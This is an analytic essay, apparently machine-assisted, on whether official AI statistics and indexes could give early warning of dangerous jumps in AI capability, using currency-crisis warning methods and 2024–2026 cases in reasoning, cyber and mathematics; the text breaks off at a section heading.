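# Do official AI statistics give warning of dangerous jumps in AI capability?

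## What official AI statistics are for, and how to test whether they give warning

Official AI statistics are the figures on AI that national statistics offices and international bodies publish, such as how many AI patents a country's inventors obtain, how many AI papers its researchers write, how much money goes into its AI companies, and what share of its firms use AI. Governments also rely on a few public indexes from outside government, above all Stanford University's AI Index. These count as official statistics here because officials read them for much the same reasons.

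Several times between 2024 and 2026, AI systems gained abilities much faster than earlier trends predicted. Such a gain is called a capability jump. Some jumps matter little outside the field, but others bring a dangerous capability, meaning one that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into defended computer networks or automating AI research without adequate oversight. With a few months' notice of a dangerous jump, a government could have defenders secure exposed systems or require tests before a release.

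Official figures might give that notice even if no one designed them to. Governments did not start counting exports to foresee currency crises, but economists later found export figures useful for that purpose.

### Who produces the figures, and why

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that compares its members' policies and sets common standards, adopted a set of AI Principles in May 2019. In February 2020 it opened its AI Policy Observatory, the website OECD.AI, to help countries put the principles into practice. The observatory's founding brochure, *A platform to share and shape AI policies*, describes a place where governments can compare policy responses, learn from each other and monitor collective progress. The data cover scientific publications, research funding, patents, open-source software and investment in start-ups.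 The OECD collects them to inform policy and compare countries, according to its *Trends & data overview*.

In February 2026 the OECD added the OECD.AI Index, a composite score for "national AI capabilities" (OECD, 2026). These are the capabilities of countries, not of AI systems. The OECD organised the index around its five recommendations to governments, on research investment, the wider AI ecosystem, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international co-operation. A country could presumably do well on all five even if no company there trains a leading model.

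Two other OECD products are more directly related to danger. The AI Incidents Monitor logs incidents and hazards to help policy makers learn about the harms AI causes, according to *About our work, partnerships and governance*. The OECD also spent five years developing nine AI Capability Indicators to help policy makers understand what AI can do and compare it with human abilities. These indicators are the main exception among official figures because they rate AI systems themselves.

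National statistics offices, such as the US Census Bureau and Britain's Office for National Statistics, mainly study AI's diffusion, meaning its spread through the economy. They ask samples of firms and households whether they use AI and for what, then scale the answers up to the whole country. They also measure jobs, output, investment and trade, which AI affects, but these figures don't identify its effects separately. The surveys' great strength is that their samples represent the population and their questions stay the same for years. The offices are therefore slow to change the questions, since rewording one loses the comparison with earlier answers. The surveys mostly cover users of AI, and include the companies that build it only as a few employers among many.

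Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index every year. The ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), covers topics including research and development, technical performance, the economy, medicine and public opinion. Much of the data comes from other organisations, including the research group Epoch AI, LinkedIn and the consultancy McKinsey, and a companion tool compares the AI ecosystems of 36 countries. The editors write that they focus on "revealing the long-term patterns underneath the headlines", and a capability jump is closer to a headline. They also acknowledge gaps in their evidence: tests are becoming less able to distinguish between AI models, leading companies disclose less than they used to, and independent testing does not always confirm what developers report.

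Official AI statistics are meant to compare countries, guide public spending and policy, and track the technology as it spreads. Few were designed to warn of sudden gains in capability, and it would be unfair to call them bad statistics for not doing so. A ministry deciding where to put research money, or wondering whether small firms are falling behind large ones, needs figures that are comparable across countries and years, and careful annual work meets that need well.

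Nobody else has filled the gap. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) examined how people forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They write that "we lack real-time indicators that would provide early warning of rapid capability gains." This is informed judgement rather than a measurement, because the review synthesises other people's research, and language models drafted most of the text under the researchers' direction and checking. Still, it is consistent with the purposes that the producers of official statistics state.

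### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time, whether or not it has been released. A frontier model that its maker uses only in-house may well be more capable than one with a hundred million users.

Researchers compare models largely through benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of tasks. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, dates from 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts around 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, and many later models scored within a few points of each other, as Sarma and colleagues recount. Researchers call this saturation. Once a benchmark is saturated, a far better model gets nearly the same score as a slightly better one, so a jump in capability may not show up in the scores.

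Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. It is a natural candidate for a warning figure because researchers have found that performance improves fairly regularly as compute and data grow. Sarma and colleagues rank compute trends among the most robust signals in AI forecasting, but caution that compute is necessary and not sufficient for progress. They are rating how consistent the signal is and don't claim that it predicts dates.

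Economists sort indicators by when they move relative to the thing they track. A leading indicator moves before it, a coincident indicator moves with it, and a lagging indicator moves after it. In the business cycle, building permits lead because a builder usually needs a permit before hiring anyone. Payroll employment moves roughly with the economy. The average length of unemployment lags, and often keeps rising well into a recovery. For AI, one might guess that orders for computer chips lead, scores on new tests coincide, and the share of firms using AI lags, because a model has to exist before a firm can use it.

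Those guesses concern the order of events, but the figures may reach the public in a different order because each has a publication lag, the time between an event and the release of the figure that records it. If an indicator moves six months before a jump but takes nine months to be published, it comes out three months after the jump, though it will still look like a leading indicator on a chart drawn years later.

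### Four conditions for a warning

An indicator gives usable warning of capability jumps only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It covers the place where the jump happens.
2. A known mechanism links it to capability.
3. It comes out before the jump.
4. It stays quiet when no jump is coming.

Coverage is the easiest condition to overlook, because a large and careful dataset can seem complete. Frontier models gain their abilities inside a small number of companies, and the rest of the world may not encounter those abilities for months. Sarma and colleagues describe a scenario that some researchers find particularly concerning, in which capability rises fast inside the laboratories while the wider economy changes slowly. Outsiders would then see little until the companies decided what to deploy, and even a flawless survey of a million firms would miss the rise in capability.

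A test for warning should require a mechanism because correlation with capability is weak evidence that a statistic gives warning. Investment, papers, patents and users have all risen over the past decade along with capability, so nearly all of these series correlate with it. Attendance at AI conferences probably does too. But a jump is a departure from the trend, and a series that only rises with the others gives no information about when a jump will come.

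For a statistic to give warning rather than match jumps in capability by coincidence, the thing it counts must affect models' abilities through a causal route that someone can describe and check. Training compute has such a route. When a company uses more calculations in a training run, the resulting model predicts text better, and better prediction tends to improve performance on tasks. Firms adopt AI in part because it has improved, but this route runs from capability to the statistic, so it can only produce a lagging indicator.

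For the timing condition, lead time is the time from the publication of a warning figure to the jump it warns of, so it is negative if the figure comes out after the jump. Suppose a statistics office surveys firms in March and publishes the results in July, and a jump happens in May. If the March answers contain an unusual movement, a later chart will show the series turning two months before the jump. But the lead time is minus two months, because nobody outside the office could have seen the movement before July. If the March figure looked normal in the July release and became unusual only after a revision in October, the lead time is minus five months.

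A test of whether a statistic gave warning should use only the figures available at the time, and economists' experience suggests that this makes a real difference. In *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data*, Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues (2017) track how one indicator's value for 2012 changed. The forecast was 4.5 in 2011 and 0.2 a year later. The first official figure, published in 2013, was −2.3, which was later revised to −7.2 and finally to −6.9. An analyst checking in 2015 whether the indicator had given warning in 2012 would see a large negative number that nobody had in 2012. Boonman and colleagues also tested two kinds of warning system on eight Latin American and Central and Eastern European countries for 2010 to 2014, and both did worse with the early estimates than with the latest data.

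Timing also depends on how often assessments are published. The International AI Safety Report, an annual assessment by an international group of experts, came out in January 2025 and then needed two interim updates, in October and November, because capabilities had advanced too quickly for an annual cycle. Sarma and colleagues cite this to support their broader argument that annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if AI with transformative effects arrives in the late 2020s.

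The fourth condition is needed because an alarm that sounds constantly would easily meet the other three, just as someone who predicts a breakthrough every month will have predicted every breakthrough. Testing this condition requires counting false alarms, and economists already have a method for doing that.

### How to score alarms

*Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed the signals approach, which monitors indicators that tend to behave unusually before a currency crisis. An indicator that crosses a threshold counts as a signal that a crisis might follow within 24 months. *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000), a US Federal Reserve study, rebuilt the system step by step and extended it to more countries.

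The method starts by defining the event to be predicted. Edison combined falls in a currency's value and in the country's foreign reserves into one index of pressure, and counted a crisis whenever the index rose more than 2.5 standard deviations above its average. Kaminsky and colleagues had used three. Edison concedes that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and it affects how many crises there are to predict. Defining a capability jump as a gain "much larger" than the trend requires the same choice of threshold.

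The method then sets a threshold for each indicator as a percentile of each country's own history, so that it flags values that are unusual for that country. Export growth, for example, gives a signal when it is among the worst tenth of the country's months. The threshold is then a fall of 6.5% over the year in Mexico, but only 0.8% in South Korea. The analyst chooses the percentile by trying a range of values and keeping the one with the best score.

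To score an indicator, the analyst sorts every period into one of four cells. Cell A holds the periods with an alarm and a subsequent event, B those with an alarm but no subsequent event, C those with no alarm but a subsequent event, and D those with neither. In an invented example, an analyst tracks an AI indicator for 40 quarters. A jump followed 4 of them, and the indicator gave an alarm in 3 of those 4. It also gave an alarm in 12 of the 36 quarters that no jump followed.

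| | Jump followed | No jump followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A = 3 | B = 12 | 15 |
| No alarm | C = 1 | D = 24 | 25 |
| Total | 4 | 36 | 40 |

The hit rate is the share of pre-jump periods in which the indicator signalled, A/(A + C), here 3/4 or 0.75. The false alarm rate is the share of quiet periods in which it signalled, B/(B + D), here 12/36 or 0.33. The noise-to-signal ratio is the false alarm rate divided by the hit rate, here 0.44. Lower is better, and an indicator with a ratio of 1 is worthless because it signals as often in quiet periods as before jumps. A ratio of 0.44 is respectable by the standards of the field, since the indicators in Edison's enlarged sample ranged from 0.26 to 2.7.

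But only 3 of the 15 alarms were correct, so an official who acted on every one would have responded to 12 false alarms.

This is because jumps are rare. Without the indicator, the odds of a jump following a given quarter are 4 to 36, or 1 to 9. An alarm multiplies those odds by the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, which is 2.25, giving odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. For an alarm to mean even odds, the noise-to-signal ratio would have to fall to one ninth, about 0.11. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) found nothing that good among the currency indicators they re-examined at the International Monetary Fund. Their best indicator, the deviation of the real exchange rate from its trend, had a ratio of 0.25. At the AI example's odds, an alarm with that ratio would be right about 31% of the time.

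An alarm that raises the probability of a jump from 10% to 20% may still be useful, and silence lowers the probability to 4% (1 quarter in 25). A 20% chance may be enough to justify a minor response, such as an extra round of testing, but probably not halting a large training run. More generally, Boonman and colleagues note that the best threshold for raising an alarm depends on how harmful false alarms are compared with missed events.

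Overall accuracy is very misleading here. The invented indicator classified 27 of 40 quarters correctly, or about 68%, but an indicator that never gave a warning would have classified 36 correctly, or 90%. Berg and Pattillo found a similar problem in practice. One version of the currency model they tested never predicted a crisis at a cutoff of 50% probability, yet it was right for about 73% of the observations.

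Their main experiment, a fairer trial than most, tested how well someone in late 1996 could have predicted the Asian crisis of 1997 using models that already existed. With an alarm set for whenever the estimated probability passed 25%, the signals model produced 83 alarms, of which 31 were correct and 52 (63%) were false. It caught 25% of the observations that preceded a crisis. The false alarm rate, as defined above, is the share of quiet observations that triggered an alarm, which was 52 out of 338, or about 15%. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that were false, but the two can differ widely. In the invented example, 80% of alarms are false and the false alarm rate is 33%.

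Berg and Pattillo judged the forecasts "not very good" but better than guesswork, since a crisis followed 37% of alarms and only 24% of periods without an alarm. Edison reached a similar view and recommended using such systems as a diagnostic tool alongside ordinary monitoring of each country. AI indicators shouldn't be held to a stricter standard. An indicator that officials could reliably use to decide where to look harder would be worth having, even if they couldn't use it to predict the month of a jump in capability.

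### Why a handful of jumps cannot settle the matter

Edison could draw on 94 currency crises in 28 countries between 1970 and 1999. The AI record since 2024 contains a handful of jumps, and the exact number depends on the definition. There is also only one world frontier to observe, so a pattern found there can't be checked against another, as a pattern found in one set of countries can be checked in a second set.

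With so few jumps to catch, an indicator can score well by luck. One that has no connection to AI and gives a warning in 15 of 40 quarters, chosen at random, has about a 14% chance of catching at least 3 of 4 jumps. If an analyst checks ten unrelated indicators of this kind, the chance that at least one matches the invented example's record is about 78%, and with twenty it is about 95%. Official sources publish far more than twenty AI series, and each can be split by country, sector or year, so someone who searches them will almost certainly find one that appears to have predicted the jumps.

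Berg and Pattillo warned of this danger in currency research, which had far more events to study than AI does. When there are few crises and many candidate variables, a search can find variables that fit the sample only by chance. Their remedy was to test a model on crises that happened after it was designed. That mostly can't be done for AI so far, because the jumps that might test an indicator are the same ones that prompted people to look for it.

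The hit rate is also much less certain than the false alarm rate. With 3 hits in 4 jumps, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from about 0.19 to 0.99, which excludes almost nothing. The false alarm rate rests on 36 quiet quarters, and its interval is narrower, from about 0.19 to 0.51. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume that quarters are independent. Evaluators can therefore say something about how often an indicator gives false alarms well before they can say how often it detects real jumps.

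Berg and Pattillo note that a good warning can be recorded as a false alarm if authorities respond to it and avoid the crisis. The same could happen if a government delayed a training run in response to an AI warning. Hardly any official AI figure has had that kind of influence yet, so this is mostly a future problem.

For these reasons, hit rates and ratios are useful here mainly because calculating them requires anyone who proposes an indicator to say what would count as an alarm and to count the false alarms. The argument has to rest mainly on mechanism and timing, which can be examined without a long history. We can check a survey's sample to see whether it includes the companies that train frontier models, and compare dates to see whether a figure came out before a jump. It would take many jumps to show that an indicator works, but a publication calendar can be enough to show that it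 gave no warning of a particular one.

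## Recent capability gains that an indicator should have flagged

Checking whether an official figure came out before a jump requires a definition of a jump and some jumps with known dates. Since 2024, AI has made unusually fast gains in mathematics, general problem-solving and breaking into computer networks. Testers recorded scores before and after each gain, so the dates and sizes can be checked.

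### How to measure a jump

The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden advances, partly to judge how likely they are in AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers ships, bridges, explosives, superconductors and much else, and expresses each jump as the number of years of progress that arrived early. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a calculation that amounts to this:

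*jump size in years = (gain ÷ earlier gain per year) − years elapsed*

Suppose a metric had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention has now taken it to 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

How far ahead of trend a jump appears depends heavily on the trend one assumes. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years early if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early if their growth rate was itself rising. AI Impacts normally assumes linear or exponential growth, and it switches to a faster trend only after two jumps in a row.

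AI Impacts reports a jump in a trend only if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Twelve of the 38 trends it examined had a clear jump of at least a century, though it had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. It found no jump of even ten years in either of its AI cases, which were the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom.

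A ten-year cut-off suits histories that span centuries, but it is far too high for warnings, where a few months matter. Six months ahead of trend seems a reasonable minimum for a jump, although this threshold is as arbitrary as Edison's for a currency crisis.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring a trend over several years requires a scale that doesn't saturate as single benchmarks do. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Its statistical model gives each AI model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. The expected score on a benchmark is then an S-shaped function of the gap between ability and difficulty:

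*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))*

A model far below a benchmark's difficulty scores near zero and one far above it scores near 100%, so a benchmark separates models well only when their scores fall in between. Because the benchmarks overlap, Epoch can compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model even if no single test is informative about both. The scale's units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

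Epoch estimated in a September 2026 data insight that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 then gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, up from the previous high of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, which is 67 days later.

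At 14 points a year, the trend predicts a gain of about 2.6 points in 67 days. The actual gain was 5 points, about 2.4 more than predicted. Fable 5.2 was therefore about nine weeks ahead of the trend. OpenAI held back public access to GPT-6 Astra for a time, so counting from its general release would shorten the gap and make the excess somewhat larger.

Nine weeks is a modest surprise, and the figure is quite uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for the recent trend is 13 to 18 points a year, and that range alone could change the figure to anywhere from about ten weeks to five. The scores are also uncertain by several points. For example, in Epoch's data from late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4.

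Revisions to the index can also exaggerate jumps. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, not 169. Epoch refits the whole index as new results come in, which can change old models' scores and probably explains the difference. Subtracting the early 166 from the later 174 would give a jump of 20 weeks, more than half of it caused by mixing two versions of the data. The remedy, as with Boonman and colleagues' currency indicators, is to record each version of the data as it was published.

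### Reasoning models, September 2024 to early 2025

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first widely available reasoning models. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, and the models work through a problem at length before answering. The full o1 followed in December. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. OpenAI released o3 in April.

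Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives index scores for these models alongside their time horizons, a measure from the research non-profit METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

| Model | Date | Index score | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 May 2024 | 132.3 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 19 |
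| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.2 | 22 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.3 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.3 | 27 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 146.8 | 91 |

Before the reasoning models, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best index score. o1 scored 10 points higher 207 days later. Epoch estimates that the best score rose by 8.3 points a year up to April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year since. At the earlier rate, the 10-point gain would have taken about seven and a half months longer than it did. At the later rate, it would have taken only four weeks longer.

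A test of whether the statistics gave warning should use the slower rate, because nobody could have known the faster one in December 2024. Epoch's estimate uses models released as late as December 2025. The index scores are also retrospective, because Epoch set the scale partly by GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The jump therefore looks much clearer now than it did in 2024, when people following the field relied on a handful of separate benchmarks and OpenAI's announcements.

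DeepSeek-R1 is a hard test for any indicator based on the size of training runs. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train R1, roughly a fifth of its estimate for the original GPT-4, yet R1's time horizon was five times as long. DeepSeek made R1 by further training DeepSeek-V3, which added less than a fifth to the compute. V3, released less than a month before R1, had a time horizon of 18 minutes. METR's intervals for the two models overlap a good deal (9 to 34 minutes for V3 and 13 to 51 for R1), so the comparison with GPT-4 is firmer.

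### Cyber capability, April to December 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, estimates time horizons for cybersecurity tasks. It requires an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than METR's main measure, and limits how much text a model may process on each task so that old and new models are comparable. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives its internal estimate by February 2026 as 4.7 months. The horizon would grow about threefold in a year at the first rate and about sixfold at the second.

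Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Anthropic made Mythos Preview available to selected partners on 7 April 2026 so that they could secure their software. The institute couldn't say by how much the two models beat the trend, because its test was nearly saturated, with Mythos Preview completing all six of the longest tasks every time.

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The seven-month estimate exceeds a six-month cut-off, but the interval is wide enough to leave real doubt that the true lead does.

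The finding applies mainly to exploiting known software flaws. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding unknown ones. Reports of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, which could reflect a sudden gain in ability or greater spending on the search. Anthropic's programme gave partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding.

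The next step was larger, at least in results. GPT-6 Astra, unveiled in September, was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber risk. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks involving real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy tasks and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any tasks in the most difficult group.

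On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. A range is a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a complete attack. The institute had reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier range, which simulated a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy had stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

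*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one. The institute had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

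The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The test therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company. But it is strong evidence that the underlying ability has improved, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the same range. We can't use the test to estimate the size of the jump in months, because Zero Energy was new and had no earlier trend.

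### Mathematics, July 2025 to December 2026

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) by the technology outlet QbitAI. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The software company Vellum, drawing on OpenAI's figures, lists Anthropic's Fable 5 at 87.8% and Opus 5 at 73.2%.

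Epoch had revised the benchmark in between. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced version 2 in its issue of 12 June, with Fable 5 in the lead. Scores from before and after such a change, which statisticians call a series break, aren't strictly comparable. A revision seems unlikely to account for a rise of more than ninety points, but the exact size of the gain is unknown.

The jump formula also works badly on percentages. A score can't go above 100%, and it tends to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even if ability grows at a constant rate. Between June 2025 and September 2026, the best score on Epoch's general index rose from about 149 to 166, or roughly 14 points a year, though the two scores come from different versions of the index. Steady progress at that rate can take a model from the bottom of a hard benchmark to the top in little more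 than a year.

Open problems, which mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, are a better guide to new ability because they have no answer key. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post by the user djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for one year was four.

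Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years is a rate below 0.94 a year, so by the formula, 32 solutions in half a year are a jump of more than 33 years. Even if every earlier year had matched the record of four solutions, the jump would be seven and a half years. By the first calculation, this is the only one of the recent AI gains to pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

That figure partly reflects greater effort, because companies and mathematicians began applying AI to famous problems once they saw that it worked, much as Anthropic's partners began searching for software flaws. One theorem can also settle several problems at once. But more effort with the models of 2024 would probably not have produced the same results. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder also found that AI's results included proportionally fewer counterexamples than human results had over the past decade, which is evidence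 against the idea that AI had only become good at finding counterexamples.

### Whether these are jumps at all

Researchers have argued for years about whether AI's abilities appear suddenly or only seem to. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, models scored near chance until they reached a certain size, then did much better. If abilities arise this way, nobody can predict them by extrapolating from smaller models.

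Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they counted in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. When they used rules that did, the same kinds of model improved smoothly.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. If a task has L steps, all of them necessary, and a model gets each right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^L. The easier of the AI Security Institute's company ranges has 32 steps:

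| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 99% turns a model that almost never completes the whole task into one that usually does. In real runs a model can retry a failed step, but the table shows how two models with fairly similar skill can get very different results. This may be true of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Astra succeeded a little more than twice as often as Sol on Irregular's hard tasks, but on Zero Energy it always succeeded and Sol never did.

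However, the all-or-nothing score is often the right one for judging danger. An intruder stopped one step short hasn't taken over the network, and an open problem with a nearly complete proof is still open. So if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about some of these gains, the gains are no less dangerous but are easier to foresee. A tester who records the average number of steps completed, as the institute does on its company range, may see that number rise while the completion rate is still zero.

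Scoring artefacts are also unlikely to explain all the gains since 2024. Epoch's indexes allow for the S-shaped relation between ability and score, and Mythos Preview was still about seven months ahead of trend on the cyber index. The general index shows a different kind of change. Epoch looked for a trend break, where the rate of progress changes, in the best scores to date from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted a single straight line to those scores, then tried 5,000 possible dates for a bend in the line and kept the one that fitted best.

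The best-fitting date for the acceleration was 8 April 2024. Progress was 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The bent line fits better than a straight one by two standard criteria that penalise extra complexity, and it did better on the stricter criterion in about 80% of resampled datasets. That is decent evidence given only 17 record-setting models. The date is much less certain than the acceleration, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch didn't test the bent line against a smooth exponential curve, so progress may have been speeding up gradually instead of changing at a particular date.

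A trend can break without any single model being surprising. With progress at 1.85 times the old rate, AI moves about ten months further ahead of the old trend every year, even if each release is only slightly better than the last. A government that watched only for individual leaps could miss this. A break can also take a long time to confirm, as the one in April 2024 did. Epoch's data extend 20 months past that date.

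The AI Security Institute said it was unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated departure from the trend or part of a faster one. Results from autumn 2026 have made a faster trend more likely, but the question is still open. In November, METR calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before.

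### How an overall index can hide a jump in one domain

Lee reports scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 166 for GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's general index. The four-point gap is about 15 weeks of progress at the recent trend, which no official would treat as an emergency. But on Zero Energy, the two models score at opposite extremes.

This isn't a fault in the index, which Epoch designed to capture the broad ability that helps on many tasks. Many of the benchmarks in Epoch's cyber index are not part of the general one, and even if they were, averaging would dilute a jump. If an index weights ten domains equally and one moves seven months ahead of trend while the rest stay on it, the index moves ahead by 0.7 months, or about three weeks, which is well within the uncertainty of the scores.

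Epoch's separate indexes for mathematics and software show the same thing on a smaller scale. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall (164) but higher in software (167). Results on ordinary office work may differ again. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two at the top of the general index.

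The obvious remedy is to track each dangerous domain separately, because even a noisy measure of cyber capability is more useful for warning of dangerous jumps than a precise measure of something broader. Domain indexes are noisier because each has fewer benchmarks to draw on, as the 3-to-13-month interval for Mythos Preview shows. Tracking ten domains also gives ten chances of a false alarm.

### Cases and dates

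To count as a warning, a figure had to be public before the date in the second column. The date for mathematics is approximate because the gain built up over several months.

| Case | Warning needed before | Evidence of the gain | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 12 September 2024 | Best general index score rose from 132 to 142 between May and December 2024 | About 7.5 months at the earlier trend |
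| Cyber: Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Score well above trend on Epoch's cyber index | About 7 months (interval 3 to 13) |
| Cyber: GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Solved Zero Energy in 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol never did | No earlier trend to compare |
| Mathematics | June 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4 from about 5% (July 2025) to 97.6% (September 2026); 32 of 100 leading open problems resolved in six months | More than 33 years for open problems, partly from greater effort; not calculable for FrontierMath |

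## Patents and scientific publications

Counts of patents and papers could be better leading indicators of AI capability than most official figures, because research usually comes before products. Someone may publish or patent a new training method long before a company uses it in a frontier model. To be useful as a warning, the counts would have to include the ideas that matter and come out soon enough.

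### How a paper or patent becomes a statistic

The OECD and Stanford HAI both take their papers from OpenAlex, an open database of more than 245 million research publications, but they pick out the AI papers differently. OpenAlex tags each publication with topics. According to the *OpenAlex Methodological note*, the OECD counts a paper if its tags belong to "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". Papers on computer vision or speech recognition qualify only if they also have one of those tags, so the OECD probably undercounts AI papers. Stanford HAI uses a program that compares titles and abstracts of English-language papers with a list of 15,000 computing topics, looking for exact matches and then for related wording.

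The next step is to assign each paper to a country. Suppose a paper has four American authors, one Chinese and one French. Stanford HAI credits one paper to each of the three countries. The OECD does the same in its raw count, but also offers a fractional count that gives the United States four sixths of the paper and the other two countries a sixth each.

Missing author affiliations are a bigger problem than the choice of method. The OECD knows the authors' institutions for only about 51% of AI papers. In Stanford HAI's figures for 2024, 39% of papers have no known country, which is more than the shares of China, Europe and India combined. That unknown share rose sharply in 2024, probably because the database changed, so it is hard to tell how much of the three-percentage-point fall in the American share that year was real.

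Patent offices give each application codes for its technical field, and analysts usually find AI patents by searching for certain codes, keywords or both. Stanford HAI uses PATSTAT, the European Patent Office's worldwide database, and counts granted patents, which an office has examined and approved, rather than applications.

| | Start of series | 2024 | Average yearly growth to 2023 | Growth in 2024 |
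|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers | about 102,000 (2013) | about 258,000 | 9% | 6.3% |
| AI patents granted | 3,866 (2010) | 131,121 | 30% | 8.2% |

China accounts for 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States for 12%, although American patents receive just over half of all citations to such patents. Such figures help governments make the comparisons they want. Denmark's AI patents, for instance, cluster in wind power and energy, so a ministry can see where Danish firms apply AI. Economists also use patent data to estimate investment.

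### How late the figures arrive

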